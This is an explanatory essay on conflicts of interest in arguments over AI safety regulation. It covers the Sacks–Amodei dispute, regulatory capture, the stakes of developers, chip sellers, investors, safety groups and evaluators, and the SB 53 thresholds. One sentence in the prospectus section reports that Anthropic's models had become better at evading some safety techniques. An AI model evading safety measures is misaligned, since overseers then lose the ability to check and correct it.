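# Conflicts of interest in AI leaders' arguments over safety regulation

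## What is a conflict of interest, and which AI rules are in dispute?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, play a leading part in the debate over how governments should regulate those models. Their executives testify to legislatures, publish essays and hire lobbyists. Their investors and rivals do much the same. Most of these people stand to gain or lose money or influence depending on the outcome. The question is how much that should lower trust in what they say about safety.

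An exchange in October 2025 shows how the question usually comes up. Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shared an essay in which he called himself "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, replied that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* described Sacks himself as a likely beneficiary of capture, pointing to a startup with products for federal contractors that his venture firm had funded that summer. Reid Hoffman, another prominent investor, then defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", and acknowledged that his own firm, Greylock,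 had invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

So the accuser, the accused and the defender all had a stake. That tells a reader very little about which of them was right.

### Primary and secondary interests

The standard definition comes from medicine, where companies fund research and pay doctors. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) defined a conflict of interest as "a set of conditions" in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a trial. Secondary interests are the other things the person might gain. Money is the obvious one, but *The Challenge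 of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) also lists professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Most of these are legitimate goals. Rules concentrate on money because officials can count it, though Thompson does not regard it as more corrupting than the rest.

Under that wider list, an academic whose reputation rests on having predicted an AI catastrophe, or on having scoffed at the idea, has a secondary interest. So does a campaign group that relies on public alarm about AI to raise funds.

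The 2009 restatement defines a conflict as circumstances that people reasonably believe create a substantial risk of undue influence. The conflict exists whether or not that influence occurs. Thompson therefore objects to the common contrast between "actual" and "apparent" conflicts. Outsiders cannot see motives, so every finding of conflict is a judgement about the person's situation. If the secondary interest has in fact unduly influenced the person's judgement, they have done something worse than have a conflict, such as negligence, misconduct or bribery.

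Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson measures by how likely the secondary interest is to sway the judgement and how much harm would follow if it did. Influence is more likely when the gain is large relative to normal earnings in that line of work, when the tie is long and close, and when the person is free to decide alone. The harm depends on what is at stake and how far the consequences reach, and effective independent review reduces the concern. By these criteria, a founder with most of her wealth in one AI developer has a more severe conflict than a professor who once took a speaking fee from it. A statement about an unreleased model, which no outsider can examine, also deserves more caution than one about a model that anybody can test.

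### Interest, bias, dishonesty and error

People who argue about motives often confuse four claims: that a speaker has an interest, that it has biased her, that she is lying, and that she is wrong. Suppose the head of a frontier developer tells a legislature that next year's models could help a novice build a biological weapon, and asks for a law that makes testing compulsory. A list of shareholders is enough to prove that she has an interest. To show bias, a critic would need some sign that she interpreted ambiguous test results in the way that suited her, such as experts with no stake interpreting them differently. To show that she is lying, the critic would need evidence that she doesn't believe what she says, such as an internal memo in which she says the opposite. Evidence about her motives or honesty can't settle whether she is wrong, because that depends on what the models can do.

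Confusing bias with lying is harmful because it makes sincerity look like a defence. Thompson notes that decision makers do not always know their own motives. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter that builds on his work, cites social science suggesting that even small gifts can influence decisions without the recipient being aware of it. The Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* summarises later work on public officials by Thompson and the political scientist Archon Fung, who name two bad defences. The "honesty claim" holds that an official's integrity makes the conflict harmless. In a "motive denial", the official assures the public that only the public good guided her. She is then asking even more of the public, since she may be deceiving herself. Their examples, from both American parties, are Donald Trump's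 allies on his businesses and Hillary Clinton on her family's foundation.

A leader's financial interest in a rule does not show that his argument for it is wrong. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reasonably says that someone with so much money in AI should expect some scepticism about his motives when he asks for regulation. It also predicts that such regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. That prediction about markets may be correct, but suspicion of Amodei cannot establish it.

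Finding conflicts of interest too readily also does harm. Fung and Thompson mention an education economist whom ethics rules barred from working on federal student loans because she, like tens of millions of other Americans, still owed money on one. Under the same standard, hardly anyone who understood the subject would be left to work on AI policy.

### Does the term fit a chief executive?

Thompson wrote about people whom others trust to put something ahead of their own gain, and the head of an ordinary company is not obviously such a person. The National Academies observe that for-profit medical companies aim both to make useful products and to earn a return for shareholders, while medicine as a profession does not have the second goal. An executive who argues for rules that favour her firm is openly doing her job, and her listeners know what she sells. Under company law, officers owe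 the corporation loyalty and must put its interests ahead of their own, so an executive would have a conflict of interest if she backed a safety rule that would ruin the company to improve her own reputation. A chief executive who speaks plainly as an advocate is more accurately called an "interested party".

An executive's primary interest changes when she takes on a different role, such as expert witness. Legislators who ask her what a model can do, or how likely a disaster is, want an accurate answer and often cannot check it. They rely on her judgement much as a patient relies on a doctor's. But excluding her may be worse than hearing her, because the people who know most about frontier models are mostly the people who build them. Thompson gives the similar case of a scientist who holds the patent on a new treatment and may be the only person able to help design a valid trial of it.

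Government advisers fit the definition most easily, because their job is to serve the public. Sacks worked for the White House as a special government employee, under ethics waivers, while he and his firm kept hundreds of technology investments. In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), the government ethics scholar Kathleen Clark called these "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis. Sacks replied that he had sold holdings at great cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflict among his firm's investments. The sales count in his favour, because on Thompson's scale a smaller stake makes a conflict less severe. The approval carries less weight, because a waiver only settles whether an official may lawfully act. His remaining investments could still influence his judgement,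 although none of this shows that his advice was bad.

The last group is the heads of organisations with a public mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a stated public purpose as well as to profit. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), his reply to the criticism, gave that status and the mission of ensuring "that AI benefits everyone" as reasons for the company's conduct in policy debates. A leader who asks for trust on those grounds has accepted a primary interest other than profit, so it is reasonable to ask whether profit might displace it.

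The National Academies separate conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties clash and neither clearly outranks the other. A public benefit corporation's duties to its investors and to its mission look more like a conflict of obligation, whereas Amodei's personal shareholding is an ordinary secondary interest. Sacks's worry that regulation would help China overtake the United States involves two public goods, security from AI and national strength, so it should not count as a conflict of interest, although his portfolio could create one.

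### Regulatory capture

In everyday debate about AI, "regulatory capture" means that a dominant company gets the government to impose rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Dickinson (2026) applies it to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that a few large companies gain a great deal from badly designed technology rules while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else, so the large companies have more reason to organise and shape the rules. Dickinson would rather rely mostly on general law on fraud, injury and contract.

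Modern research uses the term more broadly. Under the test that Wei, Ezell and colleagues set in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a policy outcome must go against the public interest and must result from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms, such as lobbying or control of the information that officials receive. Rules that are too weak, rules that shut out competitors, and a decision to have no rules can all meet this test.

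Industry influence on a law is not regulatory capture if the law serves the public well. A foolish law that a legislature passes without any help from industry is a different kind of policy failure. Wei and colleagues also regard some industry participation as desirable, because regulators need companies' technical knowledge.

Under this test, the strategy Sacks described becomes capture only if it succeeds and leaves the public worse off. He also held Anthropic principally responsible for a wave of state AI laws, and Gizmodo found little evidence that the company had brought them about single-handedly. The same questions of cause and public harm apply to his own side. Michigan Public reports that OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months for action against state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order, which Sacks had helped to shape,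 telling the Justice Department to challenge the "onerous" ones. Whether the order was capture depends on whether it harmed the public.

The definition's weak point is that nobody can establish capture without first deciding what the public interest requires, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed did not agree on that. Whether people see a company's support for a testing law as helpful or as capture depends on whether they think the law is wise. An accusation of capture cannot settle the argument about the law, because anyone who makes it has already assumed that the law is bad. Wei and colleagues warn against making the accusation while the debate is still going on, and they doubt the sincerity of some companies and investors that do.

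### The rules in dispute

When Sacks and Amodei resumed their quarrel in August 2026, Amodei answered the general charge by saying that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He was right on that point, because the dispute covers at least seven kinds of rule.

- Transparency laws make developers publish how they manage dangerous capabilities; California's SB 53 requires this of the largest ones and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, a threshold that Lawfare also reports for New York's RAISE Act.
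- Mandatory pre-deployment testing would require a check for specified dangers before release, and licensing would go further by making release depend on official approval, which Sacks compares to queuing at the DMV, the American driver-licensing office.
- Liability rules make developers pay for harm after it happens, and Sacks prefers them to an approval regime, as Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports, noting that strict European liability rules start on 9 December 2026.
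- Limits on open-weight models would restrict the publication of a model's trained parameters, which let others run and modify it; dozens of companies signed a letter against such limits in July 2026, and in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) Amodei denies ever having advocated a ban.
- Chip export controls restrict sales of advanced AI processors abroad, above all to China, and Amodei wants them tighter.
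- Federal pre-emption would override state AI laws with a national law or policy, for three years in the bipartisan House draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes.
- Limits on the pace of development would slow or halt the building of more capable systems, as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, proposed when he called for a pause in the pursuit of superintelligence.

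Hardly anyone supports or opposes all of these rules. Sacks opposes licensing but accepts liability. Amodei opposed a ten-year moratorium on state laws with no federal rules to replace them, but says he would prefer one national standard to differing state laws.

Lawmakers also combine the rules in a single bill. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The same draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A company could support that bill for safety, for relief from state laws, or for both, and its public statement might read the same in every case. The negotiators disagreed mainly over who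 would run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

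## What does each participant stand to gain or lose from safety rules?

The same safety rule can raise one company's income and cut another's, so weighing these interests means examining each rule separately. The sums involved grew much larger in 2026, when Anthropic and SpaceX, which also develops frontier models, first sold shares to the public.

### Closed-model developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their best models private and charge for access. They earn most when they can release new models quickly and customers have no cheap substitute. Licensing and mandatory pre-deployment testing could slow releases, and a finished model earns nothing while it waits for approval. Strict liability would make developers pay for harms whose cost they can't predict. But limits on open-weight models would remove some of their cheaper competitors. Federal pre-emption would save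 them from following many different state laws, as long as the national rule was no stricter. A rule that costs a developer money may still help it if its competitors are less able to afford compliance.

A joint slowdown could help or hurt the leading AI companies. When Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google endorsed a possible pause in September 2026, critics distrusted their motives. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that such a slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*). But a pause would delay the income that investors are counting on, and global markets dipped on the Monday after the announcement.

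The three closed developers' interests differ. Google has a huge search business to fall back on. It also sells computing to Anthropic and agreed to buy some of Anthropic's stock, so a rule that hurt Anthropic would help Google's models but hurt Google as a supplier and shareholder. OpenAI has yet to sell shares to the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the offering in 2027, which gives OpenAI's executives a reason to avoid any rule that might lower the share price before then.

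### Anthropic's stock offering

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, which briefly put the company's value above $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). Even at the lower valuation, Anthropic's shareholders would gain or lose $15 billion from a rule that moved the company's value by one per cent.

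By early November, Anthropic had also committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It needs fast revenue growth to pay for that, so a rule that held back a new model for six months would cost it far more today than when it was a small startup.

Before the sale, Anthropic had to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so it is a useful check on what a company says elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's public-benefit status requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance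 of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

That duty lets directors turn down money. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Gadinis said Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public-benefit charter is an attempt to avoid that situation, but it doesn't force directors to choose the public's side. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society.

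The stronger protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. But the seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The offering has made these same people rich. The founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal stake considerably, though someone who gives away 80% of $10 billion still keeps $2 billion and may decide where the other $8 billion goes.

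Anthropic also told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures from any company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz, by contrast, finds that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

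Anthropic's warnings to investors are extraordinary for a prospectus, but mild compared with Amodei's public estimate, which Nolan reports as a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Their inclusion suggests that Anthropic doesn't talk about catastrophe only to frighten legislators, since it would then probably have left the subject out when asking investors for money. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because disclosing a risk helps protect a company from later lawsuits, so lawyers tend to include anything that might go wrong.

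According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic warned investors that stricter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated countries innovate and grow faster. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company also warned that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", and that it might face enforcement that similar rivals escaped. It expects to continue its political advocacy anyway. These warnings that regulation, and even Anthropic's support for it, could cost the company money count somewhat against the view that its policy work is simply a plan to profit from rules. But a company would not use a list of its own risks to mention that a rule might hurt American startups more than itself, so nothing can be inferred from that omission.

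### Open-weight developers and their customers

A company that publishes a model's parameters can't withdraw them later or monitor how people use them. It therefore has more to lose from liability for misuse, and from any licence that requires continuing control of the model, than a company that can cut off a customer's access. Outright limits on publication would end this business.

Meta used to be the leading American example, but its position has shifted. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and in April 2026 it released its Muse Spark model without publishing the parameters. Meta would now lose less from limits on open-weight models than when it relied on its open Llama models. Chinese startups made most of the best open models, Olson reports, so they would lose the most from a ban.

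Some of the most powerful supporters of open models make their money from other products. The chief executives of Microsoft and of Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, have both embraced open models. Every business that runs such a model needs computing power, so a chip seller benefits if customers can choose among many free ones. Nvidia's interest became more direct in November 2026, when it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open models (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). The same summary reports that Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprises rose 195% in a year, compared with 110% for its data-centre business as a whole. Many of these customers could run open models themselves.

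Ordinary business users want cheap models that they can adapt with their own data. Some American companies use Chinese open models to save money and to protect themselves from frontier developers that might one day compete with them. Olson thinks that restricting Chinese models might cause many of these companies to revolt. The same companies would benefit from testing and liability rules that made developers responsible for faults in the models they sell, as long as prices didn't rise too much.

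### Chip export controls

Nvidia and Anthropic disagree openly about selling advanced chips to China, and each one's position suits its business.

Looser American export controls would give Nvidia a large additional market in China and a chance to win back customers there before they switch to Chinese suppliers for good. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia is plainly thriving without the Chinese market. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, $107.6 billion of it from data centres, and its forecast of about $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China. According to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia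 would stop shipping even the older Hopper chips for which it had licences.

Stricter controls could also affect Nvidia's sales elsewhere. Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, say that Washington is tightening limits on overseas access to computing as well as on chips. The Chinese government has an interest in describing such controls as bad for American business. Huang resigned in November after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. The executive reportedly played a key part in more than $7.5 billion of chip sales to China. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*, reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November, said it was confident that he posed no national security risk, and gave a committee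 of independent directors oversight of export compliance.

Anthropic gains from tight export controls on chips because they handicap its Chinese competitors. The controls may also leave more chips for American buyers. Computing is so scarce that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term ones. In its prospectus, Anthropic noted that export restrictions had already affected how suppliers allocate chips around the world, but it presented further changes as a risk to its costs. Amodei's public argument for controls is about security. In January 2026, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

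Nvidia and Anthropic are also business partners. Nvidia is one of seven investors that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock, so it gains when Anthropic prospers. Anthropic has suffered from export controls on its own models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended all customers' access to them until the department lifted the restrictions.

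Whether the controls work depends on how much they slow Chinese AI, how quickly Chinese chipmakers catch up, and how many chips reach China anyway, not on either company's motives. Nvidia knows a lot about the chipmakers and Anthropic knows a lot about what extra computing does for a model, so both are worth hearing from, preferably along with someone who doesn't sell chips or models.

Cloud companies earn more when customers train and run more AI. Anthropic alone has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. A limit on the pace of development would threaten that income far more than a transparency law would. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have a stake in competition policy. Anthropic told investors that its deals with them could draw antitrust scrutiny.

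### Venture investors and David Sacks

A venture investor's interest in regulation depends on their portfolio. An investor in a closed frontier developer gains from most rules that help that developer. An investor in startups that build products on other companies' models wants many cheap models to choose from, and so has reason to oppose licensing and limits on open weights. Andreessen Horowitz, which lobbied for action against state AI laws, led a 2023 funding round for Mistral, a French open-weight developer. Investors can still judge their opponents fairly. Gavin Baker, a technology investor and critic of Amodei, said that Amodei was surely sincere in his latest proposals, while noting that they "would be good for his business over the long-term".

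Sacks was an investor and a government official at the same time. In 2025 he was President Trump's "AI and crypto czar", with the status of special government employee, which let him keep an outside job while working for the government for up to 130 days a year. In March 2026 he gave up the czar post and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations but does not run policy. Articles later that year describe his position differently. Kahn called him the "former" czar in August and Olson called him a White House AI adviser in September, and both descriptions are defensible.

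American criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The official who appoints them can waive the ban after finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. The White House gave Sacks two such waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings, and they said they had also sold much of their AI holdings. In November 2025 *The New York Times* counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It also reported that his public filings did not give the value of the holdings he had kept.

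Sacks rejected that article and said his team had debunked its accusations before publication. He also said that ethics officials had approved the arrangement and that selling cost him money. This defence is partly persuasive, because the sales removed part of the conflict. But outsiders can't judge how severe the rest was without knowing what the remaining stakes were worth, and they can't tell much about that from the number of companies on the list.

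One investment shows how the two roles could reinforce each other. In July 2025 Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors, raised $22 million in a funding round from Craft. Gizmodo noted that the press release described Craft as "co-founded by White House AI adviser David Sacks". His government job served as advertising in the announcement, whether or not he did anything for Vultron. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him whether he had exceeded his 130-day limit.

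Rules that delayed new models or made them more expensive would probably reduce the value of a portfolio like Sacks's, while a rule that weakened the biggest developers might increase it. His opposition to licensing matches his financial interest about as well as Amodei's support for export controls matches Anthropic's. But while Sacks was in office, he also had a duty to put the public first. Since March 2026 he has had a narrower official role, and listeners should treat much of what he says about regulation as the view of an investor with good access to the White House.

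### Safety groups and evaluators

People who campaign for safety rules also have interests at stake, though they rarely stand to make billions from the rules. Many safety groups depend on donors who worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster. A group that concluded the risk was low would find it harder to keep those donors. Laws on testing and transparency give such groups more work and influence, while federal pre-emption could override state laws they spent years promoting. Olson adds that many safety groups employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models for research.

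Some of the money for safety groups comes from people with shares in AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded safety research for years, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic's success could now create far more of this funding. The company has pledged at least 5% of its stock, worth roughly $75 billion at the offering price, to a public-benefit fund, and in the third quarter of 2026 it recorded $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations. Charities that hope for some of this money have a reason to want Anthropic's shares to do well, and perhaps to criticise it less. Because a strict limit on AI development could shrink the fund, safety groups could have a reason to play down danger, whereas their critics usually accuse them of exaggerating it to please donors.

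Third-party evaluators would gain work and authority from a law that required outside tests. They might lose both if the law reserved testing for government experts. They also need developers to give them access to unreleased models, so they have reason not to offend them. Anthropic has suggested METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, as a possible evaluator. Olson reports that sceptics point to "a laundry list of financial and personal ties" between the two, but does not itemise them. One known tie is that METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and left it in 2024. That history would worry a competitor whose models METR had to judge, though it is no evidence that METR has treated Anthropic leniently.

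The best-known dispute about a safety advocate's finances concerns Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In 2024 the centre's advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors. That July the online publication Pirate Wires drew attention to his stake in Gray Swan, a startup that sells tools for testing and securing AI models. Critics argued that the bill would bring the startup customers. In response, Hendrycks gave up his shares, stayed on as an unpaid adviser, and challenged the bill's opponents in venture capital to sell theirs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

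While Hendrycks held the shares, he had a conflict of interest by any standard under which Sacks has one. A stake in a young company can become very valuable, and a bill's sponsor has some influence over its wording. The stake can't explain why he feared AI, because he had already organised a public statement in 2023 on the risk of extinction. It could more plausibly have affected which remedy he preferred, since outside audits suited Gray Swan better than, say, a government laboratory would have. Critics of investors should make the same allowance for those who disliked regulation long before they owned AI shares. Selling the shares removed his financial interest, but his reputation and his centre's funding still depended partly on people taking the danger seriously.

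### Employees with equity

Anthropic's offering made many of its employees rich, and their wealth now depends on the share price. Like any other shareholder, they would lose money from a long pause or a slow licensing system. They also have more influence than most shareholders, because the company needs their skills and because it created a special class of stock that lets them vote on certain matters.

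Former employees who criticise the industry have mixed interests too. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". A former employee who calls for a slowdown while still owning shares is arguing against her own financial interest, which makes her warning more credible. But Umoh observes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from an attempt to clear their names.

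The table gives each group's usual interests. Individual companies and people can differ from their group, especially when they hold shares in one another.

| Group | Main interest | Rules it gains from | Rules it loses from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developers | Fast releases and few cheap substitutes | Open-weight limits, pre-emption, chip export controls, possibly a joint slowdown | Slow licensing, strict liability, a slowdown that binds only them |
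| Open-weight developers | Freedom to publish and wide use of their models | Exemptions for small developers, pre-emption of stricter state laws | Open-weight limits, liability for other people's misuse |
| Chip sellers | As many buyers as possible | Few; they gain mainly when governments loosen export controls | Export controls, open-weight limits, limits on the pace of development |
| Cloud companies | Growing demand for computing | Pre-emption of state laws that slow their customers | Limits on the pace of development or on overseas access to computing |
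| Business users | Cheap, reliable models that they can adapt | Testing, developer liability | Limits on open-weight models, especially Chinese ones |
| Venture investors | The value of their portfolios | Pre-emption; for owners of frontier shares, the same rules as closed developers | Licensing; for backers of smaller startups, open-weight limits |
| Officials with holdings | The value of what they kept, and political influence | Depends on the holdings | Depends on the holdings |
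| Safety non-profits | Donations and influence over policy | Testing, transparency, limits on the pace of development | Pre-emption without strong federal rules |
| Third-party evaluators | Work and access to models | Mandatory outside testing | Testing by government alone |
| Employees with equity | The share price and their professional reputation | Mostly the same rules as their employer | Long pauses, slow licensing |

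## How could a safety rule benefit the company that asks for it?

Asking for a safety rule can serve a company's own interest even though the rule costs it money. Economists explained why decades ago.

### How a burden can become an advantage

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler listed what an industry can get from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of competitors, restrictions on substitutes for its product, and fixed prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, an American agency that had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. An AI licensing office could control entry in much the same way, and limits on open-weight models would restrict a substitute for closed ones.

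Stigler's theory explains why companies want favours, and Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might also want a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a leading company's cost of making each unit and $5 to its competitors' cost. The competitors cut output or charge more, and the market price rises by $3. The leader now earns $2 more on every unit. In general, a company gains when the price rises by more than its own costs. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war.

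Under most AI safety rules, a developer pays for a safety plan or an audit once, however many customers it has, so the expense gives it no reason to charge more per query. The leader gains only if the expense makes some competitors close, sell themselves or never start. So anyone who says a safety rule will entrench the leaders needs to name the companies it would keep out.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how moral and financial interests can support the same regulation. Baptists in the American South wanted the state to ban Sunday sales of alcohol for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, profited from the same ban because it closed their legal competitors one day a week. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists supplied an argument that politicians could repeat in public.

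The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this to AI, casting safety advocates as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers. It argues that competition gives the developers reason to seek protection from the state, since the technical lead has alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and the price of a given quality of AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023. It adds that the developers know more about the technology than legislators do, so they can help define legal categories in a way that shifts the burden onto others. They have also already paid for their lobbying operations, while entrepreneurs who haven't yet entered the market have no lobbyists.

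The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory explains motive and opportunity well. R Street accepts that many advocates are sincere and that people in an industry may share their concerns, so one company can be both bootlegger and Baptist. But R Street doesn't work out who would pay under any particular AI law, and the theory alone can't show this.

### What a $10 million rule costs

Suppose complying with a rule costs every developer $10 million a year in staff, tests and legal advice. In August 2026 Kahn relayed a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, a figure that projects recent sales over twelve months. The table compares a company of that size with three smaller ones, first without an exemption and then with one for companies with revenue below $500 million.

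| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 25% | 0% |
| $499 million | 2.0% | 0% |
| $501 million | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

Without the exemption, the rule could easily ruin the smallest company but would barely affect the largest. The exemption reverses their positions, because the smallest company pays nothing and the largest still pays its $10 million.

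The company just above the exemption threshold is now worst off. It pays about 130 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does, and it competes with slightly smaller companies that pay nothing. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs $50 million in extra sales to recover the $10 million. So a company with $499 million in revenue would gain nothing from growing until it reached about $549 million. It might hold back its growth or sell itself to a larger developer that already has a compliance department. A sale would concentrate the industry further, even though the legislature wrote the exemption to protect competition.

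Delay affects companies differently from paperwork. If a month's wait for approval cost each developer just 2% of that month's revenue, the $65 billion company would lose about $108 million, over ten times its compliance bill, and a $600 million company would lose $1 million. A rule that mainly delays releases therefore costs the leaders far more money, though it may still put the smaller company in greater danger if that company has one product and little cash.

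### What Baker, Sacks and Amodei claimed

These effects were at the centre of a public argument in August 2026. The technology investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that he had heard from several people he trusted that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker interpreted this as a plan for Anthropic and the US government alone to decide who could use the most powerful AI. Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed it. Baker's account is second-hand and the company denies it, so it is weak evidence.

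Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, which was easier to check. In Kahn's summary, Sacks argued that only Anthropic could easily comply with the rules it wanted, so those rules would eliminate startups and open models. Sacks added that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

Amodei replied on X that this was a false choice. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect weak people better than mob justice does. He also said Anthropic tries to "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". As evidence, he cited the exemptions in California's SB 53 and SB 1047. He also cited a testing process that Anthropic had recommended to the White House and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under which frontier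 models would face stricter tests than less advanced ones. He made a similar claim about the proposed slowdown of frontier development, which raises separate questions about the leaders' advantage.

### The terms of SB 53 and SB 1047

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets two thresholds, according to its text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations is a "frontier developer". A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The act's fines, of up to $1 million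 per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

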